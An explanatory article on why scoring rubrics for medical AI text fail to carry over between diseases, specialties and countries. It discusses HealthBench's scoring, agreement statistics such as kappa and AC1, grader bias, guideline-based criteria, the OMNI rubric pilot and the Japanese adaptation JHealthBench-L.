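# Why scoring rubrics for medical AI text do not carry over between specialties, and how clinicians' backgrounds bias the grades

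## How are medical AI answers graded, and what would it mean for a rubric to carry over?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many kinds of medical text, including answers to patients' questions, summaries of clinical notes, and lists of possible diagnoses. This text is harder to grade than a multiple-choice exam because a good reply to a patient can take many forms, and a reply can fail as easily by leaving something out as by saying something false. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to score the text against a *rubric*, a written set of criteria with rules for turning judgments into a number.

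Good rubrics take a long time to write. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, reports that physicians took 8 to 16 hours to write each case, before any review. It is therefore tempting to reuse a rubric that worked for one disease on another. A rubric *transfers* if it keeps its meaning, its reliability and its scale when it is applied to a new disease, specialty, task or country. Transfer can fail because the criteria do not fit the new material or because the marks depend on who the graders are, and a published average score does not separate these two problems.

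### How a reader study works

In a *reader study*, people read a set of outputs and grade them under a fixed protocol. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 evaluations by human graders and recommends a procedure based on them.

The investigators begin by choosing cases, which may be patients' questions, invented vignettes or real notes. This choice limits what they can learn, since routine questions cannot show how a system handles an emergency. In most of the reviewed studies, graders read 100 outputs or fewer. In studies of clinical decision support, a high-risk use, the median was 22 outputs and two graders. Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs and six graders for that use.

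Each system then answers every case, ideally from an identical prompt, and investigators often collect clinicians' answers for comparison. Masking the source of each answer before grading prevents a grader's opinion of AI from affecting the grade. Only 41 of the 142 studies (29%) reported masking, and 80 gave no information about it.

Graders also need training, because a 1-to-5 scale means little until someone explains what separates a 3 from a 4. Tam and colleagues outline how this might work for a tool that summarises emergency department notes. Four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist receive two hours of training and score a pilot batch of ten summaries. They discuss their disagreements, the organisers revise the guidelines, and the seven then grade the full set over two weeks.

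Investigators can average the remaining disagreements or adjudicate them. In the procedure that Tam and colleagues propose, an expert panel helps the graders reach consensus, the organisers update the guidelines and retrain the graders, and the cycle repeats until agreement reaches a set level. Adjudication gives cleaner scores, but the graders' agreement then depends partly on conversations that the written rubric does not record. A new panel that receives only the rubric may agree much less well, so agreement measured before adjudication is more useful for judging whether the rubric will transfer.

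In an early and influential reader study, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) collected answers to 140 consumer health questions from one panel of clinicians and from two Google models, including the medically tuned Med-PaLM. A different panel, nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom and India, graded the answers without knowing their source. They judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers to be in line with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of the clinicians' answers. Only one clinician graded each answer, which lets a study cover more questions on the same budget but leaves no way to check whether a second clinician would have given the same mark.

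### Generic, shared and case-specific criteria

The items on a rubric, called *criteria*, vary in how specific they are to the case. A *generic rubric* applies the same broad criteria to every answer. One example, from the review by Tam and colleagues, is "Is the information presented balanced and unbiased?", which graders mark from 1 to 5. This criterion can be used for both migraine and melanoma only because each grader supplies an idea of what a balanced answer would contain and compares the AI's answer with it. That *reference answer* may exist only in the grader's head.

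Other criteria are narrower but still recur across many cases. Zheng and colleagues compiled a bank of 73 such criteria for physicians to consult, including "Do treatment recommendations include follow-up advice?" A grader can answer yes or no, but adequate follow-up for a sprained ankle differs from adequate follow-up for a kidney transplant.

A *case-specific rubric* goes further and specifies the medical content to check for. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, quotes two such criteria: "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", which adds 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose", which subtracts 8. (Warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much of it causes bleeding.) This moves much of the judgment from the grader to the physician who wrote the criterion. If that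 physician forgot something, every grader will miss it.

In practice, rubrics mix these types. Each case in ClinConsensus has 30 yes-or-no criteria that its developers describe as case-specific, but only about 42% of the criteria are unique to one case. Keeping some shared criteria is useful because a criterion that recurs in hundreds of cases gives researchers enough data to measure how well graders agree on it, unlike one written for a single patient.

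### HealthBench and its scoring formula

HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, combines shared and case-specific criteria. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all. Most of the conversations are synthetic. Physicians listed types of situations, and a language model pipeline wrote dialogues to match. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the next reply.

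Thirty-four of the criteria are *consensus criteria*, which several physicians validated. They cover critical behaviours, such as sending someone to emergency care, and recur across 3,671 conversations. Each of the remaining criteria applies to only one conversation.

HealthBench normally uses a language model to decide whether a reply meets each criterion, and OpenAI checked this automated grader against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data from that check, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments, usually two per case. All of these judgments concern the 34 consensus criteria, so they are not direct evidence of how well physicians agree on the far more numerous criteria written for single conversations.

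Every criterion carries between -10 and +10 points. Negative points attach to things a reply should not do, so "meeting" a negative criterion is bad. The score for one reply is:

score = (points of all the criteria the reply meets) ÷ (sum of the positive points only)

In an invented case, a patient on warfarin has missed a tablet and mentions black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care and 5 for advising them to report the missed dose to their clinic, and it subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose. A reply that tells the patient to seek urgent care but also recommends a double dose earns 10 - 8 = 2 of 15 possible points, or 13%.

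The formula lets points for good content offset points lost for harmful content. A reply that met all three criteria would score 7 out of 15, or 47%, despite telling a patient who may be bleeding to double a blood thinner. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points without a transparent rationale, so different items may follow different standards. The critics have an interest in faulting HealthBench, but the objection is fair, because nothing in the formula guarantees that an 8-point harm in cardiology is as serious as an 8-point harm in dermatology.

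Even implementations of the same benchmark handle negative scores differently. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) raise any negative reply score to zero before averaging. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, averages first and raises the result to zero if it is negative. Suppose one reply to the warfarin patient meets only the -8 criterion and another meets only the +10. The average is 33% with the first method and 7% with the second.

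### Measuring agreement between graders

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of responses on which two graders give the same verdict. Its weakness is that graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. *Chance-corrected* statistics try to remove that free agreement, and the common ones share a form:

(observed agreement - chance agreement) ÷ (1 - chance agreement)

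A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ only in how they estimate chance, but the difference can be enormous. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 responses and agree on 86 of them:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A passes** | 83 | 7 |
| **Grader A fails** | 7 | 3 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if two graders kept their pass rates but marked at random. Both would pass a response 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 - 0.82) ÷ (1 - 0.82) = 0.22.

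AC1 is based on the assumption that graders agree by luck only when they are guessing, and that lopsided marks are a sign of little guessing. For pass/fail marks, its chance term is twice the pass rate times the fail rate, here 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.86 - 0.18) ÷ (1 - 0.18) = 0.83. If the graders had each passed half the responses and still agreed on 86% of them, both chance terms would be 0.5 and both statistics would be 0.72.

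*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example, in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They first judged whether each trial had randomised individuals or communities, and almost all fell under individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Their verdicts on whether each trial was of good quality were more evenly split. Agreement on that question was 87%, with a kappa of 0.74 and an AC1 of 0.75.

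Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer AC1. That seems hasty for medical AI, where rare failures are often the reason for the study. Of the 17 responses in the table above that at least one grader failed, both graders failed only 3. This disagreement should worry anyone relying on the two graders to catch bad answers, but they would not see it from an AC1 of 0.83. Reporting both statistics along with the table is safer.

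The verbal labels often attached to these numbers add to the problem. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, 0.22 is "fair" and 0.83 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that the labels are inappropriate for AC1 and that kappa values do not compare reliably across studies. The problem with comparing kappa values matters for transfer because, if a rubric moves to a disease where models do well and nearly every response passes, kappa can fall sharply even though the graders are just as careful as before.

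For marks on a numerical scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the graders or random error. It has several versions, which can give different results for the same scores. Suppose one grader gives three responses 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague gives them 2, 3 and 4. The *consistency* ICC is 1 because the two graders' scores differ by the same amount each time. The *absolute agreement* ICC counts that one-point gap as error and is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency figure above the absolute one is a sign of systematic bias between graders.

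### Bias and noise

That one-point gap is a *bias*, a steady shift in one direction. A grader's bias is usually called *severity*. *Noise* is variation with no pattern that anyone could correct for, as when the same grader marks one response generously and the next harshly.

Adding graders reduces random error but not a bias the graders share. If each grader's marks scatter by about 10 points, independently of the others, the average of nine graders scatters by only about 3. But if all nine trained in the same department and mark 6 points too low, their average is also 6 points too low, and adding a tenth grader from that department will not help. A *crossed design*, in which every grader scores the same responses from every system, offers partial protection. A strict panel then lowers every system's scores by the same amount, so the differences between systems stay accurate even though the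 scores themselves are too low.

Terms for differences between graders vary, which can mislead. Borgohain and Mariathas follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in using "level noise" for steady differences between individual graders, and "pattern noise" for differences that depend on the combination of grader and case. Calling a grader's severity "noise" makes sense for a large panel that divides cases at random among its members, because strict and lenient grading then looks like random variation. With one or two graders, the same severity biases the final score.

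Rubrics produce bias too. If a rubric has no criterion for drug interactions, every reply that ignores them will score too high, no matter who grades it or how well the graders agree.

### What transfer requires

So high agreement in a new specialty doesn't prove that a rubric has carried over. The criteria must also cover what matters in that specialty, which is a medical question rather than a statistical one. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, offer one indication that scenarios can suit a new setting better than the criteria for grading answers to them. They had a language model sort HealthBench's material by whether it suited Japan, and it classed 82.1% of the scenarios as directly applicable but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria.

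For a rubric to carry over, graders must also still agree when they apply it to answers from the new specialty. They may agree almost unanimously on a criterion such as "recommends appropriate follow-up" where one guideline dominates, but split where practice varies. Investigators therefore have to measure agreement again in the new specialty, taking the pass rate into account.

The hardest requirement to check is that a given score still means the same quality. Even physicians' scores differ widely between benchmarks. When Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 ClinConsensus cases and other physicians to grade them, the answers met 34% of the criteria on average. On HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 13%, according to figures that Inspect Evals reproduces from the original paper. The cases, criteria and formulas all differ, so the gap does not show that one group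 practised worse medicine. But a model that scores 30% would fall short of the physicians on ClinConsensus and more than double their score on HealthBench.

The way a criterion is worded can change the score a reply gets. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied HealthBench Professional, a later set built on clinicians' conversations. Some of its criteria award full points for "at least one of the following". They split each of these into separate items that shared the points equally, then had the same automated grader mark the same replies again. On the conversations with such criteria, scores fell by between 8 and 16 points, depending on which model answered and which one graded. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 19 points, because replies could now earn partial credit.

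Splitting all the bundled criteria also left the ranking of six models unchanged under two common graders. A rubric may therefore transfer to another specialty well enough to show which of two systems is better, but not well enough to justify using the same pass mark.

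## Why does a rubric written for one disease misjudge another?

Suppose a team of dermatologists writes a rubric for AI replies to patients with skin complaints. One item, worth 2 of the 10 points, is "recommends appropriate follow-up". A patient with stable eczema asks about moisturisers, and the reply ends with "see your doctor in the next week or two". That is acceptable, though probably sooner than the patient needs.

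A second team then borrows the rubric for headaches. A 74-year-old describes a new headache, a tender scalp and a jaw that aches when chewing, and the AI's reply ends with the same sentence. These symptoms suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cut off blood to the eyes and blind a person within days. Doctors who strongly suspect it start high-dose steroids at once, usually before any test confirms the diagnosis, because a patient who waits a week or two may go blind.

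Both replies recommend follow-up, so the grade depends on what the grader takes "appropriate" to mean. A rheumatologist who treats arteritis will fail the second reply, but a grader who mistakes the case for a tension headache will pass it. If two graders make that mistake, they will agree perfectly, and the study will report a reliable score. The rubric never specified how soon a patient needs to be seen, but the item worked for eczema because the dermatologists already knew this.

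Writing medical knowledge into a rubric item helps graders who lack that knowledge, but the more an item contains, the fewer cases it fits. A grader who has never heard of arteritis can correctly apply "tells the patient to get medical help the same day", but that item wrongly fails the eczema reply. A compromise such as "recommends follow-up within a time that fits the risk" sounds more precise than the original, but the grader still has to know both the risk and the time. A conditional item ("same day if arteritis is possible, otherwise within weeks") handles these two diseases but needs another clause for every disease added. Faster ways of generating specific items make this tradeoff easier to manage but don't remove it.

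### Facts, harms and points

What a good answer must contain changes from one disease to the next, and often within a disease. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built test cases from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and illustrated their method with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. An unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the rhythm, while a stable outpatient needs drugs to control the heart rate, an anticoagulant and attention to risk factors. A rubric item written for the outpatient, such as "recommends a drug to control the heart rate", would reward a dangerous plan for the unstable patient. Even a separate rubric for each disease may therefore be too coarse to grade answers about different patients with that disease.

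The harm from leaving something out also depends on the disease. In their 2025 study of HealthBench in Japan, Hisada and colleagues describe a patient with sickle cell anaemia who could not see a doctor immediately and asked about over-the-counter painkillers. A Japanese model suggested paracetamol and ibuprofen and advised contacting a doctor if the pain persisted or got worse. That answer would be thin but tolerable for a sprained ankle. In sickle cell disease, however, fever can mean a serious infection and chest pain can mean a life-threatening lung complication. The reply mentioned neither symptom, gave no doses, and scored -0.222. A grader using a generic 1-to-5 item for completeness would mark the answer down in both cases, but would have to decide by how much.

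Bergamaschi and colleagues deal with this by grading the severity of the error on a four-point scale, from "adherent / acceptable" to "major deviation". A language model calibrated against physicians' ratings grades each plan by comparing it with reference criteria for that case. "See your doctor in the next week or two" could therefore earn the top mark for eczema and the bottom mark for arteritis. The scale works for both diseases only because somebody has written separate reference criteria for each.

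Point weights cause a further problem, even when the grader knows the disease. In the invented rubric, a rheumatologist who fails the arteritis reply on follow-up takes away 2 points, so the reply can still score 8 out of 10. Two points made sense for eczema, where late follow-up seldom does much damage. The weights reflect what mattered in the original field, and they stay the same unless someone changes them. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, weights its 23 criteria by clinical severity. Those weights make sense for women's health but are little help in cardiology. *MedProbeBench* (2026), which tests how well models write medical guidelines, keeps four broad dimensions fixed but derives new weights for each of its 50 tasks. Each task also has its own criteria, for a total of 1,236.

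Changing a rubric's weights seems to take more expertise than changing its wording. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese practice. A language model drafted the changes, and specialists accepted its proposals for 80.7% of the criteria, while physicians made the changes to the points. The team takes this as evidence that weighting needs specialist judgment. They may well be right, but they instructed the model to leave the points alone, so the study could not have shown that a model can do the weighting.

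Another option is to stop good content from making up for dangerous content. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reply no points for a case if it makes any error on a list of safety-critical errors. Under that rule, the arteritis reply would drop from 8 points to 0, but only if the list for arteritis included a delay of a week or two, which would not be on the list for eczema.

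### Items that stop applying, and readers who change

Some rubric items have no correct answer in a new setting. One HealthBench criterion checks whether a reply distinguishes short unsupervised use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, from longer supervised use. The patient in that case has scalp psoriasis and cannot afford another clinic visit. In 2025, Hisada and colleagues used a model to sort the criteria, and it marked this one as inapplicable in Japan, where clobetasol is available only on prescription. A good reply for a patient in Japan would therefore fail this criterion.

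The follow-up item can also be irrelevant. A question about how vaccines work requires no follow-up, but the grader still has to enter something for that item. Suppose a reply meets 6 of the 8 items that apply to it, and 2 more do not apply. It scores 60% if the grader fails it on those two items, 75% if the grader skips them and 80% if the grader passes it on them. Some studies let graders mark items "not applicable", which is fairer but gives different cases scores out of different totals.

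The reader of the text matters as much as the disease. "See your doctor" makes sense as follow-up advice for a patient. A hospital discharge summary is written for the doctor, so appropriate follow-up there means naming the clinic, the date and the person who will chase the outstanding blood results. In a radiology report, it may mean recommending a repeat scan after a stated interval.

Patients also differ as readers from one country to another. When a person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, GPT-4.1 replied in Japanese, recommending lean meat, fish, tofu and natto. The reply failed a criterion that required advice to eat more protein to feel full, with examples such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Hisada and colleagues attribute the failure to the Western food list. But the failure was partly justified because the reply never told the patient to eat more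 protein, and a single verdict on the whole criterion doesn't show which part the reply failed.

### What reviews found about the rubrics in use

Generic items leave much to the grader, so it matters how common they are. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 evaluations and sorted the qualities graders were asked to judge into 17 dimensions. They grouped these under five principles, whose initials spell QUEST: the quality of the information, the model's understanding of the question, its style of expression, the safety of its advice and the trust users can place in it. The dimensions include accuracy, comprehensiveness, usefulness, clarity, empathy and harm, and graders usually rated them on agreement-style scales such as 1 to 5.

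Tam and colleagues adapted most of QUEST's definitions from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. A comprehensive response, for example, should "cover all critical aspects of the user's query". Such general definitions suit a framework meant for all of medicine, but they have no medical content. The arteritis reply could score well on usefulness, because it tells the patient to do something practical, and very badly on harm, if the grader recognises the disease. QUEST works better as a list of topics that a rubric should cover than as a rubric for graders.

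The reviewed studies were also spread unevenly across specialties, with 12 from radiology, 9 from urology, 8 from general surgery and fewer than 5 from most others. Evaluators in emergency medicine often looked at time-critical decisions and triage, while those in plastic surgery and otolaryngology often looked at patients' satisfaction and cosmetic results. A rubric written for plastic surgery or otolaryngology might therefore have no item about time.

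Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, compared 71 studies, the earliest from 2023. They classed 26 as clinical, meaning that the AI supported professionals in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 45 as public health, which covered information and education for patients and the public. These are some of the qualities that the two groups measured:

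| Quality | Clinical studies (of 26) | Public health studies (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 16 (62%) | 29 (64%) |
| Agreement with guidelines | 7 (27%) | 5 (11%) |
| Coverage of essential content | 7 (27%) | 16 (36%) |
| Ease of understanding | 7 (27%) | 20 (44%) |
| Logical structure | 4 (15%) | 1 (2%) |
| No internal contradictions | 4 (15%) | 2 (4%) |
| Same answer when asked again | 2 (8%) | 6 (13%) |
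| Potential for harm | 2 (8%) | 10 (22%) |
| Suitable warnings | 1 (4%) | 0 |

Both groups of studies assessed factual accuracy, but clinical studies more often assessed guidelines and logic, while public health studies more often assessed whether a layperson could understand the answer and use it safely. Many of the counts are too small to support firm conclusions, and the table shows what researchers chose to measure, not whether borrowing a rubric distorts a score. Still, the last row shows that only one study in 71 assessed warnings as a separate quality, even though a missing warning is close to what went wrong in the arteritis reply.

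Studies sometimes used the same label for different criteria. Yang and colleagues classified "usefulness" as relevance in some studies, completeness in others and clarity in others, depending on how the researchers had defined it. Five studies gave no definitions.

Clinicians from a single specialty did all the grading in 19 of the clinical studies and 32 of the public health studies, or 72% of the total. Nine public health studies and no clinical ones used panels that mixed clinicians with others, such as patients or students. Single-specialty panels make sense when the cases come from that specialty, because the graders know what "appropriate" means there. But these panels also hide gaps in a rubric, because the graders don't need the missing knowledge written down.

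Eight clinical studies (31%) and 15 public health studies (33%) used rubrics devised for that one study. Another 3 clinical and 11 public health studies combined several methods, sometimes including such a rubric. Five-point scales were used in 11 clinical and 13 public health studies. Only one study in each group used a validated instrument, a questionnaire that other researchers had already tested. Researchers who reuse one of these rubrics in another specialty therefore usually have no record of how well it worked in the first.

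### The case for building criteria on guidelines

One response is to base a rubric's medical content on published guidelines, so that it doesn't depend on who writes the rubric or who grades with it. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, a critique of HealthBench. They say that HealthBench may turn regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into a standard because its criteria rest on expert opinion. They see the greatest danger in low- and middle-income countries, where local guidelines may differ from HealthBench's criteria and neglected tropical diseases are common, since the benchmark barely covers those diseases.

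They propose linking each criterion to a version-controlled clinical guideline, which records every change, so that developers can find the affected criteria when a recommendation changes. Criteria with stronger evidence would count for more, using ratings from GRADE, a widely used system for judging the certainty of medical evidence. Override rules would cover cases where the context calls for something else. Developers could use the same criteria to test a model and to reward it during training. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the team drew on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines but ran no evaluation, so the proposal is untested.

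Good evidence supports the complaint about expert opinion. While adapting HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected were defects in the original rubrics, unrelated to Japan. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another, which several physicians had contributed to, both awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for it. Checking rubrics against a common source should catch such contradictions.

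But experts may already rely on guidelines more than the critique suggests. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional and found direct support in a guideline or similar document for about 86% of those that concerned clinical facts or decisions. Mutisya and colleagues criticised the original HealthBench, where the share could be lower. If it is nearly as high, linking criteria to guidelines would mostly make existing support visible, and the hard part would be the criteria without guideline support.

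A rubric that weights items by the certainty of their evidence can give too little weight to important ones. Same-day treatment for suspected arteritis can save a patient's sight, but the case for it rests on weaker kinds of evidence than the case for many eczema creams, because a trial could not ethically leave patients untreated. If points depended on certainty alone, recommending the cream could score higher than recommending the arteritis treatment. GRADE also includes a separate rating of how strongly a guideline panel recommends an action. That rating would be a better basis for points, but it still would not measure how much a particular omission harms a particular patient.

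### Where guidelines are missing or disagree

In *BMJ Best Practice*, editors supply expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal, so a rubric built on it includes some opinion, though with a named and dated source.

It is worse to conclude that something is wrong because a document doesn't mention it. Kaul and Khurshid describe a woman with recurrent pancreatitis and a variant in the gene linked to cystic fibrosis. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question about her case and ran it through an automated check that relied on the drug's official label. The check accepted "ineffective" as correct because labels cover only approved uses, and this was not one. When they attached the published case report, the same model answered "effective, with low certainty". This is a single case, chosen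 to make a point, and a drug label is not a guideline. But a rubric writer would make the same mistake by marking a treatment as wrong only because no guideline supports it.

Rubrics are hard to write for patients with several diseases, even when each disease has a good guideline. In another published case that Kaul and Khurshid use, an 87-year-old with heart disease had swollen feet, a side effect of one of her drugs. Her physician stopped that drug and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, recommended increasing the diuretic and described its answer as guideline-directed. The AI's plan might well have scored higher than the physician's on criteria taken from the heart failure guideline alone.

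In principle, disagreement between countries is easier to handle. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice* on 82 topics and found differences in diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs, dose limits and reasons to operate. They wrote 731 scenarios around these differences, each with separate criteria for the US and international editions. This works if both guidelines exist and the study specifies which one applies. Otherwise, a grader can fail a sound reply for following another country's rules.

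A mismatched rubric can lower scores substantially. One HealthBench case about acute chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated rubric awarded 9 points for giving Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues collected 54 replies to the Japanese version of the case from 18 models, and none earned those points. Forty-eight replies earned them when the criterion used Japan's number, 119. The overall score of one unchanged reply from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

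Some places have few guidelines to choose from. *Newborn and child health national and provincial clinical practice guidelines*, a review covering South Africa, Nigeria and Malawi from 2017 to 2022, found 40 guidelines, of which 19 were on communicable diseases and only 8 on non-communicable ones. Anyone building a child health benchmark there would have firm support for criteria on malaria but might have to borrow or improvise criteria on childhood cancer.

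Guidelines do not always rest on a careful reading of the evidence, either. *Clinical practice guidelines within the Southern African development community*, an older study, scored guidelines for HIV, malaria, pre-eclampsia, childhood diarrhoea and hypertension on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The median score was 83 for clarity and 14 for rigour of development. Criteria based on these guidelines would be easy to trace and apply, but would often still rest on opinion.

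The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to applying this proposal. It has 1,536 items, and every criterion containing a medical claim links to a passage in a particular version of a guideline, textbook or similar source. Reviewers also checked that the recommendation fitted the patient's age, condition, test method and country, and independent experts settled conflicts between guidelines. The team has not yet tested how well the links work when a guideline changes.

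Basing criteria on guidelines also created a new way to misjudge replies, because some criteria required the reply to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. A reply could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not citing anything. On average, models earned 17% of the points for matching a case to its evidence and 37% for applying the evidence correctly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that replies based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit.

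Grading still required judgment even with the links. Three senior physicians graded replies to 159 of the cases and agreed least on whether a reply had applied the evidence properly to the patient. On those criteria, kappa for individual physicians ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, compared with averages of 0.81 across all the criteria. A guideline can establish that suspected arteritis is urgent, but each grader still has to decide whether "see a doctor as soon as you can" is urgent enough.

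## What happened when the same rubric was used across specialties, tasks and countries?

In their review, Yang and colleagues doubted that any single standard would work well for judging both clinical and public health uses of AI. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) were more hopeful. Their paper, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, presents a generic rubric for AI output in any area of health care, including images and videos, which they piloted on four very different tasks.

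### One rubric, four tasks

OMNI began as six broad items modelled on HealthBench. Over three rounds, a panel of 23 experts turned them into ten: accuracy, safety, recognising uncertainty, completeness, clear communication, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions and avoiding coerciveness, which covers manipulative or engagement-seeking language. Graders mark each item on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or choose "not applicable".

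Before scoring, the grader imagines the answer an expert would give in that setting. The grader then starts at "strongly disagree" and raises the rating only as far as the most serious flaw allows. Eight of the 15 graders later said they had been only "somewhat confident" in forming that reference answer.

| Task | Outputs | Graders | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering health questions from Reddit | 150 | 4 medical practitioners | 6,000 |
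| Making health images and videos | 40 | 4 clinical pharmacists | 1,600 |
| Answering continuing education questions in pharmacy | 40 | 3 pharmacy academics | 1,200 |
| Writing letters from oncologists to primary care physicians | 20 | 4 oncologists | 800 |

That makes 9,600 ratings of 250 outputs. Fifty of the Reddit outputs were replies from users the forum had tagged as physicians, and AI models produced everything else.

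Two graders chose exactly the same response between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. The AC2 values are much higher partly because AC2 gives credit for near misses. With the weights in this study, two graders one point apart get 89% of the credit for a perfect match, and those two points apart get 56%. The AC2 calculation also excluded "not applicable" responses, which the percentages included.

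When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the scale's four points into "agree" and "disagree", agreement between graders rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They concluded that much of the variation was in the strength of the ratings rather than their direction. That is partly right, but merging categories raises agreement even among graders who mark at random, from 25% on a four-point scale to 50% on a two-point one. In the least consistent task, two graders still disagreed about the direction, or about whether the item applied, 41% of the time.

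The "not applicable" responses show more directly where the rubric did not fit. Graders chose this option for over 30% of the referencing ratings on Reddit, and for over 30% of the ratings on referencing, empathy and recognising uncertainty for images and videos. For the oncology letters, they chose it for more than half of the ratings on referencing and on avoiding coerciveness. A doctor writing to another doctor seldom cites papers or tries to keep the reader engaged, so in practice graders scored the letters on something closer to an eight-item rubric.

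A rubric item can also apply but mean something different. Graders scored the letters for empathy, but a doctor reads such letters, and the person who might need empathy is the patient. Twenty-four comments on the letters criticised insensitivity or a missing patient perspective, while another 24 praised a respectful tone.

After the pilot, 9 of the 15 graders (60%) said that some projects might need to drop items, and 12 (80%) said that some might need extra ones, for example on reproducibility. All 15 said they would reuse or recommend OMNI, but they were investigators on the study, so their requests for changes are stronger evidence than their approval. The final instructions sensibly guide teams in selecting items for each scenario, but this means two studies can both report OMNI results without having measured the same things.

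### What the four panels cannot show

GPT-5 was used in all three text tasks. More than 90% of its ratings were positive on seven of the ten items for Reddit questions, five for oncology letters and only three for pharmacy education. This does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 is better at advising patients than at teaching pharmacists.

But medical practitioners graded the Reddit replies and pharmacy academics graded the education answers. The academics may have been stricter, the education questions, which came from a pharmacy casebook, may have been harder, or a teaching answer may have to cover more than a reply to a worried patient to count as "complete". The task, the panel and usually the profession changed together, so the pilot cannot separate their effects. The initials in the paper suggest that two pharmacists sat on both pharmacist panels, which would make 13 graders rather than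 15. Even with that overlap, nobody graded both the Reddit replies and the letters.

Cornelisse and colleagues compared models statistically only on the same task, where one panel graded both. In these comparisons, GPT-5 received a larger share of negative OMNI ratings for referencing than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on Reddit questions and in pharmacy education. On the oncology letters, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not differ significantly on any item, although a sample of 20 letters would reveal only a large difference.

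### Moving HealthBench to Japan

OMNI's graders had all trained in Australia, so the pilot could not test the rubric in another country. JHealthBench-L, the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tests this better and uses case-specific criteria. Hisada and colleagues began with 80 consultations and dropped one, a request to translate English into French, because it had no sensible Japanese equivalent. The other 79 had 1,030 criteria.

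After a language model had translated these and drafted adaptations, one specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted each criterion, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The 1,030 criteria ended up as follows:

| Outcome | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Kept with the same text | 240 |
| Changed to fit Japan | 335 |
| Changed in wording only | 231 |
| Changed for general improvement, such as correcting an error in the original | 58 |
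| Changed, reason unclear | 148 |
| Deleted | 18 |

The team also added 10 new criteria and changed the points on 14. Two language models each labelled the reasons for the changes twice, and a reason counts as unclear unless all four labels agreed. In 110 of the 148 unclear cases, at least one label gave Japan as the reason. So between 33% and 43% of the original criteria changed because of the country.

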